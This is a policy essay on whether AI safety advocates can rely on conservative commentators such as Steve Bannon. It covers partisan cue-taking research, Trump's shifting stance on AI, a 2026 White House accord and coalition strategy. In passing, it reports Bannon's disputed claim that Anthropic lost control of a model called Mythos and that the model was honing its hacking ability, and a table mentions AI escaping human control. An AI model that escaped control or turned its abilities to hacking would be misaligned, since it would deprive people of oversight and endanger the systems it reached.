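An outlet whose audience admires Trump takes a risk when it contradicts him, and an older experiment gives some idea of how large that risk might be. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2018), Barber and Pope could quote Trump truthfully in either direction, because during his first campaign he had made both liberal and conservative statements on the minimum wage, abortion, guns, health care and other subjects.

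BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* describes a survey of a representative sample of 1,300 Americans, who were divided at random into three groups. One group answered policy questions with no mention of Trump. The second read a liberal statement of his, for example that he supported raising the minimum wage above $10, before giving their own view. The third read conservative statements.

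Participants were assigned what to read at random, so a difference between the groups must come from either Trump's statements or chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 percent of strong Republicans who read nothing about Trump supported the higher wage, against 55 percent of those who read that he supported it. About 15 in every 100 would then have changed their answer because of him. If a conservative statement from him lowered support to 30 percent, another 10 in 100 would have changed their answer the other way. People with firm views on wages should not change their answer in either case.

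Many people changed their positions, in both liberal and conservative directions. Those most likely to follow Trump were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives. The conservatives were the most surprising group, because they accepted liberal policies when they learned that Trump supported them. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty was a stronger motive than any ideological principle.

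In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (Barber and Pope 2023), the same researchers later found that party leaders influenced people less on issues those people considered important, particularly when a leader departed from the party's usual ideology. They questioned the same people twice, so they knew beforehand how much each person cared about an issue.

Both conditions would have helped Trump in September 2026. Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll had named AI as one of their top two issues, and Republicans commonly oppose regulation. A typical Republican who heard that Trump considered AI fears a hoax was therefore likely to move toward his view. A site like WorldNetDaily, which covers all kinds of news for such readers, had little to gain by disagreeing with him.

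Bannon's position is harder to judge. His listeners are probably strong Republicans, which should make them follow Trump. But people who listen to political talk for hours each week know a lot about politics, and many of his listeners may care about AI after a year of warnings about it. Both should make them resist Trump. They had also heard two leaders disagree, while the people in the experiment heard only from Trump.

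The studies also measured voters' survey answers, so applying them to outlets requires a further inference. A listener who sides with Trump on AI may keep listening to Bannon for his views on immigration. Commentators are also conservatives themselves and might follow Trump out of loyalty, even without pressure from their audience. Figures on how *War Room*'s audience changed after September 15 would be far better evidence, as would a poll that asked the same Republicans the same questions about AI before and after Trump's posts.

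### The White House accord and the midterms

Anyone who adopted Trump's view on September 14 had to reconcile it with an agreement he signed two weeks later. On September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

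The accord is much weaker than what the Humans First letter called for. Companies volunteer for the audits and hire the auditors, and no official can block a model's release. But the accord is also hard to reconcile with Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax, since audits would then be unnecessary. He may have wanted to calm the public or prevent a stricter law without changing his mind about the danger.

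The accord tested two groups. Commentators who follow Trump should have welcomed it, even if they had just endorsed his posts, and the signatories of the letter should have called it inadequate. There is no known verdict on it from Bannon, Sundance or WorldNetDaily. Bannon's is the largest gap in the record, because the accord gave him part of what he wanted and would have tempted him to declare victory and credit Trump.

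In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Trump's language had begun to soften around the same time. Early that month, according to Reuters, he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on November 19 that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Between May and November, Trump had favored guardrails, opposed them, laughed at them, signed up to some and then opposed robust ones, so a commentator who tried to follow him on AI would have had to change position repeatedly.

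After the election, Bannon told The New York Times that "we're having a civil war inside the Republican Party". Raw Story's *'Strap in'* (2026) presented the remark as a forecast of a fight over the future of Trump's movement, in which AI is only one of the subjects. Hilden (2026) reported in *Steve Bannon finally fed up with Trump’s ‘dumpster fire’* that Bannon spoke of a "dumpster fire" on December 2 while watching a livestream of Trump during his own show. Hilden connected this remark with the scandal over Trump's intervention at Nvidia, but the timing alone doesn't prove that Nvidia provoked it, and Hilden was writing for AlterNet, a left-wing site whose readers enjoy stories of Republican infighting.

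Over the year Bannon's tone toward Trump changed much more than his demands did. In January his guest said rival advisers were pulling Trump in different directions. In May Bannon signed a letter full of praise. In September he defended his opinion of Trump to an audience that had just heard Sanders insult him, and by December he was complaining on air. Trump was much weaker by then, so candor was less risky. Four moments are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with Bannon having fixed views on AI and adjusting how strongly he blames Trump for ignoring them.

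### Whether anyone withdrew the bubble message

Events also tested the claim that AI is a bubble. By late 2026, Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year and AI had proved famous conjectures in mathematics. The people who called AI a scam had not led their audiences to expect either development. Daniel Horowitz, Rickards and Bannon are not known to have retracted or amended their claims in response.

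How much the commentators had to retract depends on the claim. Someone who is 50 percent sure that AI shares are far overpriced might put the chance of a crash within a year at 30 percent if they are and 10 percent if they aren't. A year without a crash should then lower that person's confidence only to about 44 percent, because such a year is fairly likely either way (70 percent if the shares are far overpriced and 90 percent if they aren't).

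Suppose someone is 50 percent sure that few customers would want AI without subsidy or pressure. Revenue growth like Anthropic's might have a 5 percent chance of happening if that were true and a 50 percent chance if it were false. Seeing that growth should lower this person's confidence to about 9 percent. The figures are only illustrations, and a critic could reply that investors still subsidize many users, which would make the growth less surprising.

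Horowitz could therefore have kept his warning about prices and conceded that many businesses want AI enough to pay for it. The concession would have done little to weaken his position, because his argument against bailouts doesn't depend on the technology being worthless. In his column of November 30, 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic's record share sale, he was still warning of debt and a bailout, so he wasn't following the market. He wasn't following the president either, since he accused Republicans of leading the way to a bailout.

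Bannon's remark about bailouts "when they come" shows that he, too, still expected a crash ten months after Media Matters recorded his "storm warning" about the economy. He had less to take back about AI's capability, because his contempt for the people who build AI had never extended to the building itself. In April, according to StationLM, he was telling listeners that Mythos continued "to work to perfect its ability" to hack.

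Rickards had the most to correct, since he had dismissed the forecast that AI would produce novel insights by 2026 and told investors to watch July 29. In August he was advertising another presentation about the coming crash.

AI skeptics can handle such tests better. Readers can check Gary Marcus against the terms of his bet, and Daron Acemoglu, who attended the September summit, told Salon that recent progress had changed his forecast. Both did this while continuing to criticize AI companies.

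## How far AI safety advocates can depend on these commentators

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that AI safety advocates, who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, have talked for years about how to organize conservatives. Whether they can depend on Bannon, Allen and the other commentators varies with their purpose. Someone trying to find out how dangerous AI is wants a reliable source, an organizer wants people who will hold the same position next year, and a lobbyist wants people who can make politicians act.

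A commentator can be good in one of these three roles and bad in another, and contradicting himself does a different amount of harm in each. If a host says both that superintelligence is impossible and that it needs to be banned, listeners learn little about the risk from his warnings. An organizer has to worry about the contradiction only if the host might eventually decide that superintelligence is impossible. A senator may never notice it, because a senator's office counts calls and seldom examines the callers' premises. Calling AI shares overpriced does no harm in any of the roles, since AI can be both overpriced and dangerous.

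### Are they good witnesses?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and then hears a host warn about it. The host would give this warning 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and, because alarming stories suit his show, 80 percent of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such situations, he would warn in 90 of the 100 where the danger is real and in 720 of the 900 where it is not. The danger is therefore real in 90 of the 810 situations where he warns, so the listener's estimate should rise from 10 percent to about 11.

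A more careful host also warns 90 percent of the time when the danger is real, but only 20 percent of the time when it is not, so his warning should raise the listener's estimate of the chance of danger to about 33 percent. Both hosts catch the same share of real dangers, so his warning is stronger evidence only because he raises fewer false alarms.

Repetition makes the careless host more misleading. A listener who hears him warn ten times and treats each broadcast as fresh evidence will go from 10 percent to about 27. But the ten warnings come from the same man with the same habits, so the listener should stay close to 11. A listener learns more when such a host is reassuring. If he looks at a new AI model and declines to warn, the listener should drop from 10 percent to about 5, a bigger change than a warning justifies. This is why Joe Allen's admission that Anthropic could simply shut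 Mythos down is informative.

Nobody can measure these rates for real hosts, but Bannon looks more like the careless one. He kept saying that Anthropic had lost control of Mythos after Allen had corrected him. In Blaze Media, Jon Stokes wrote that Bannon would tell any reporter who listened that AI was draining the aquifers, though all American data centers together account for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption. A data center can still strain a dry county's water supply, however, and Stokes works for an AI company. Allen is harder to place. He told Transformer that he was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought that warnings from people who were convinced could support a social movement even if the warnings were exaggerated. If he passes on a warning because it will move people, his audience learns little from hearing it from him.

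A commentator who is a poor source of evidence about AI can still be a useful partner to AI safety advocates, who can get their evidence from researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. The advocates lack a way to reach people who will never read Hinton, and Bannon is good at reaching them. Bracy, a progressive, wrote in *The Critics are Right* that the most compelling argument she had heard for regulating AI came from Bannon.

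These commentators can help AI safety advocates by rallying public opposition, which policymakers can take into account even if the commentators lack technical expertise. But if they also make exaggerated claims, AI companies can rebut those and ignore the safety researchers' arguments. The aquifer story could weaken the case against superintelligence in this way.

### Do they keep their position?

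In September 2025 several speakers at the National Conservatism Conference attacked the AI industry. Users of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued about whether to welcome them in the discussion *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. One commenter, dr_s, wrote that Trump's movement was loyal to him rather than to any ideology. The commenter said this gave an alliance "a single point of failure", because many of the allies would disappear if Trump came out in favor of AI.

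Trump roughly tested the prediction a year later, when he called fears of AI a hoax. Bannon repeated his warning the next day. Others on the right agreed with Trump, including Clark (2026) in *Trump Unveils ‘AI Force,’ Rightly Slams 'Radical Left Dumocrat' Hoaxes*, on the conservative site RedState. But neither Clark nor Sundance is known to have been an ally of AI safety advocates, so their agreement with Trump does not show that allies deserted. A fair test would be to ask the sixty-odd signatories of the Humans First letter whether they would sign it again.

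The same commenter suspected that many populists mainly disliked the politics of today's chatbots. If so, a company could win them over with a conservative chatbot that was no safer than the others. This is a serious worry about conservatives whose main complaint is "woke" AI, a complaint that featured in much of the right-leaning news coverage of AI's harms before 2025. It is less of a worry about Bannon, who objects to superintelligence itself, which he calls a demon, whatever its politics. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who later signed the Humans First letter, asked dr_s how many Trump supporters they had talked to about AI. His question was fair, but another commenter pointed out that Miller was himself a poor sample because he already belonged to the AI safety community.

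Bannon has been more consistent about the danger than about the remedy. Within a year he backed a ban on superintelligence, government approval of new models and a quarantine of China. That would frustrate an organizer who needed him to back one bill, but fixed demands have drawbacks too. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that AI safety advocates have to keep changing what they ask for because the technology keeps changing. A few years ago they might have campaigned for a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since learned to get better results by giving models more computing power when they answer, which such a limit would miss. Leicht thought a mass movement would struggle to change its demands because its members would see the change as a betrayal. Bannon has taught listeners to fear AI without attaching them to one rule, so they might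 accept a new rule more easily.

### Do they deliver political pressure?

The best evidence that AI safety advocates can depend on these commentators is the Senate's removal of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, reported that the compromise between Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn collapsed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Her vote mattered more than the final count of 99 to 1 suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if the other 47 senators all opposed the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to remove it. Woolf named Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as Republicans who had rebelled, and Blackburn would have been the fourth.

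Many others besides Bannon pressed against the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the leaders of Congress, and a Republican state senator in Texas published an open letter because the moratorium would have undone a law that protected children. Nobody can tell whether Blackburn would have withdrawn without the calls from Bannon's side. Leicht is wary of popular movements but counted Bannon among the people who turned public opinion into votes, and thought the pressure worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

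The populists have since had less success getting new rules. Amy Kremer, who now chairs Humans First, led a group to the office of the speaker of Florida's House to demand that he pass a state AI Bill of Rights. Spitfire News reported that he would not hold a vote on it. In May 2026, Trump called off even a voluntary testing scheme, three days after the Humans First letter requesting a mandatory one.

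Stopping a measure is easier than passing one, because four senators may be enough to stop it, while a new law needs both houses and the president. Even a Congress controlled by Democrats would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Populists could help most in getting that signature or those votes. Kremer told Transformer, "I know the president can be moved on issues," but she and Bannon have not yet moved him on mandatory testing.

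### Where the alliance would hold and where it would split

People who support the same policy for different reasons may disagree about its details. The table shows which policies follow from the claim that AI shares are overpriced and which follow from the claim that AI could escape human control.

| Policy | Does it follow from the price claim? | Does it follow from the danger claim? | What could split the alliance |
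|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing bailouts | Yes | Yes | A rescue with strict safety conditions |
| Limits on data centers | Partly: owners should pay for new power lines in advance | Partly: a national cap would slow AI development | A company that pays all its own costs |
| Opposing preemption | No | Yes, while federal rules are weak | A strict federal law that overrides the states |
| Testing and approval before release | No | Yes | Distrust of the officials who approve models |
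| A ban on superintelligence | No | Yes | Fear of losing to China |
| A government stake in AI firms | No, if the government has to buy the shares | Unclear | Whether ownership would make the government more careful or less |

The alliance should be strongest against bailouts, because both claims support opposing them and nobody has to compromise. But some bailouts could divide it. In the Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer distinguishes overt bailouts, such as the 2008 Wall Street rescue, from covert ones, in which the government quietly suspends its usual rules. His example is the airlines, which regulators allowed to merge when the 2001 aid proved too little. If a failing AI company asked to merge with a giant, critics of the bubble would call it a covert bailout, but some people who fear superintelligence might welcome it because it would leave one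 fewer company in the race.

Data centers draw the most protesters, but these protesters' motives overlap least with the fear of superintelligence. Transformer described a July 2026 march against a local project in New Jersey that brought together Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Few of them knew more about Humans First, the event's co-host, than its name. If protesters block three of a company's ten planned data centers and the company builds those three in other states, AI develops as fast as before. Only a national limit would change that, and people who mainly want to protect their own town have less reason to campaign for one.

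The alliance held together on preemption in 2025, although some members were defending the states rather than trying to prevent a catastrophe. Woolf reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene called the moratorium "a violation of state rights". The alliance could split if Congress considers a law that requires strict testing nationwide but cancels the states' own rules, because people who fear superintelligence should probably accept that bargain and those who care most about the states' powers should refuse it.

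Testing before release appeals to anyone who fears that an AI will escape or help a terrorist. But Leicht pointed out that a company can keep its most advanced models for its own use, which may be a setback for safety even though it looks like a victory. A rule that applies only at release would not cover such a model, even if the company were using it to build the next one.

A ban on superintelligence would probably divide conservatives most. Bannon and Glenn Beck have called for one, but The American Conservative argued that retreating from AI "would hand the future to rivals". Bannon and Bernie Sanders also disagree about China, and *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described the two men's policy proposals as "far apart".

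They are closer on public ownership. NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026) covered Sanders's proposal for a public stake in the largest AI companies, and Compact counted both men as supporters of partial nationalization. This policy follows from the fear that a few owners will rule everyone else, but it fits badly with the claim that AI companies are overpriced. If the government paid $150 billion for a tenth of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and the shares then fell by two-thirds, taxpayers would lose $100 billion. They would avoid that loss if the company had to hand over the shares for free. Ownership might also make the government less cautious, because a safety official who delayed a profitable model would cost the Treasury money.

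### If the market crashed

A crash in AI shares would test the alliance more than any bill would. Scherer told The Capitol Forum in May 2026 that eight technology companies made up between a third and 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500. If their shares halved and the rest held steady, the index would fall by 17 to 20 percent, and millions of people with retirement accounts would be angry at the AI industry.

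That anger could make regulation easier. The companies would have less money for lobbying and campaigns, and any that needed a rescue could hardly refuse conditions, such as independent tests of every new model. According to Shepard and Birnbaum, Trump argued in September that the economy depends on leaving AI alone. He would find that harder to argue, but he could instead argue that a struggling industry cannot afford new rules.

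The anger might also produce the wrong rules. After the 2008 crash, Congress passed a law about banks and lending because they had caused the trouble. A crash in AI shares would naturally lead to rules about debt, accounting and circular deals. Daniel Horowitz would welcome those rules, but they would do little to stop a company from losing control of a model.

After an AI crash, many people might conclude that the danger had been hype too. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay about the politics of AI safety, wrote that if AI "will simply not really work", then worrying about it "just isn't all that important". The reasoning is sound, but it would apply only to a crash caused by the technology failing, not to one that began when data-center loans fell due.

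If AI share prices crashed, how much people's fear of AI fell would depend on what they thought share prices measure. One listener might put the chance of danger at 10 percent and think a crash almost as likely if the danger is real (50 percent) as if it is not (60 percent). After a crash, that listener should still put the danger at about 8 percent. Another might start with the same 10 percent but believe that high share prices show how powerful AI is, and so think a crash much less likely if the danger is real (15 percent) than if it is not (60 percent). After a crash, that listener should put the danger below 3 percent.

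How audiences react to a crash would depend partly on what commentators are telling them now. People who have heard that AI companies borrowed too much would have little reason to change their minds about superintelligence, while people who have heard that AI is a scam would think the crash proved it. Bannon could keep making both of his charges, since he has always said that the industry's leaders would wreck the economy and endanger humanity. AI safety advocates could prepare by saying before any crash that it would reveal little about the danger from AI, because waiting until afterwards would make this sound like an excuse.

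### The argument over alliances

The Future of Life Institute has made the most public bet on such alliances. In March 2026 it announced a set of principles for AI in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists Bannon among its signatories, along with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader "fighting for the same thing". Politicians find it hard to dismiss such a group as a front for the other party.

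But the signatories may not want the same thing. The declaration has 34 principles under five themes, according to Dawn, so a union can sign it to protect jobs and a pastor can sign it to protect children. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. The institute's best answer to this concern is its earlier statement against superintelligence, which Bannon and Beck also signed. That statement made a single demand, which was clearly about superintelligence and not chatbots.

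Humans First began as an attempt to build a similar coalition among ordinary voters. It grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group that lent it money. The progressive organizer Alexander McCoy led its left wing, and Kremer led its right wing. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the attempt ended a month after a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall. Kremer said it "just wasn't going to work" because the left and the right used different words and worked in different ways. Humans First became a conservative group, and Allen, who had helped found it, left over the split.

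The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives a reason to regret that outcome. It describes an imaginary astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth and, between interviews, posts about zoning reform. People would start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause. The essay therefore advises AI safety groups to stay nonpartisan, say nothing about other issues and cultivate champions in both parties. This is hard to do with Kremer, who helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. She answers that a movement's members have to trust its leaders, and that conservatives trust her because of her record. The essay and Kremer can both be right if the nonpartisan groups supply the evidence while separate organizations on the left and the right each ask for the same law.

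Leicht objected to building a movement at all. He warned in 2025 that if AI safety funders created popular groups, opponents would call all public support for regulation fake, including support that already existed. Within a year they were doing so. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks to do the most good. The Daily Wire said the group "poses as conservative". Some facts supported the critics. Coefficient Giving, a funder rooted in effective altruism, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Kremer said she was "not for sale", but she would not say how much the center had lent Humans First, and the group had not repaid the loan.

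The best reply to the charge of fakery is that Bannon was fighting the moratorium half a year before Humans First was incorporated. The Dossier conceded that the organizers had "harvested" Bannon's and Beck's views rather than created them. Leicht likewise objected to manufacturing support but credited Bannon with channeling real support. His argument suggests that AI safety advocates should brief commentators who already agree with them, be open about who pays for what, and be slow to found new groups. But they can't simply stay out of public view. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that their habit of working quietly had left a vacuum that lobbyists and populist politicians were filling.

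Critics on the left worry about what happens if the alliance succeeds. Spitfire News pointed out that Republicans such as Trump and Ron DeSantis would enforce many of the laws it wins, and that rules meant to protect children from chatbots could force every adult to upload identification. A law requiring companies to test their most powerful models would not require anyone to show identification, so people worried about identification could support testing and still oppose age checks.

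Some conservatives are just as wary of their partners. Rachel Bovard told the 2025 conference that "coalitions are only means, not ends", according to Blaze Media, and said that conservatives had to be "Machiavellian" in building them. *A tale of two ballrooms*, published in The Argument, identifies her as a vice president at the Conservative Partnership Institute. She meant the technology investors on her own side, but her rule applies equally well to AI safety advocates, many of whom are secular and more concerned about extinction than about the human soul.

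Partners who treat each other as a means to an end will not make sacrifices for each other. Bovard wants the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries in AI, so she would probably oppose a treaty that stopped American companies, even if AI safety advocates had loyally supported her on other bills. Because she is frank about her limits, advocates can ask for her help against preemption or a bailout and look elsewhere for votes on a treaty.
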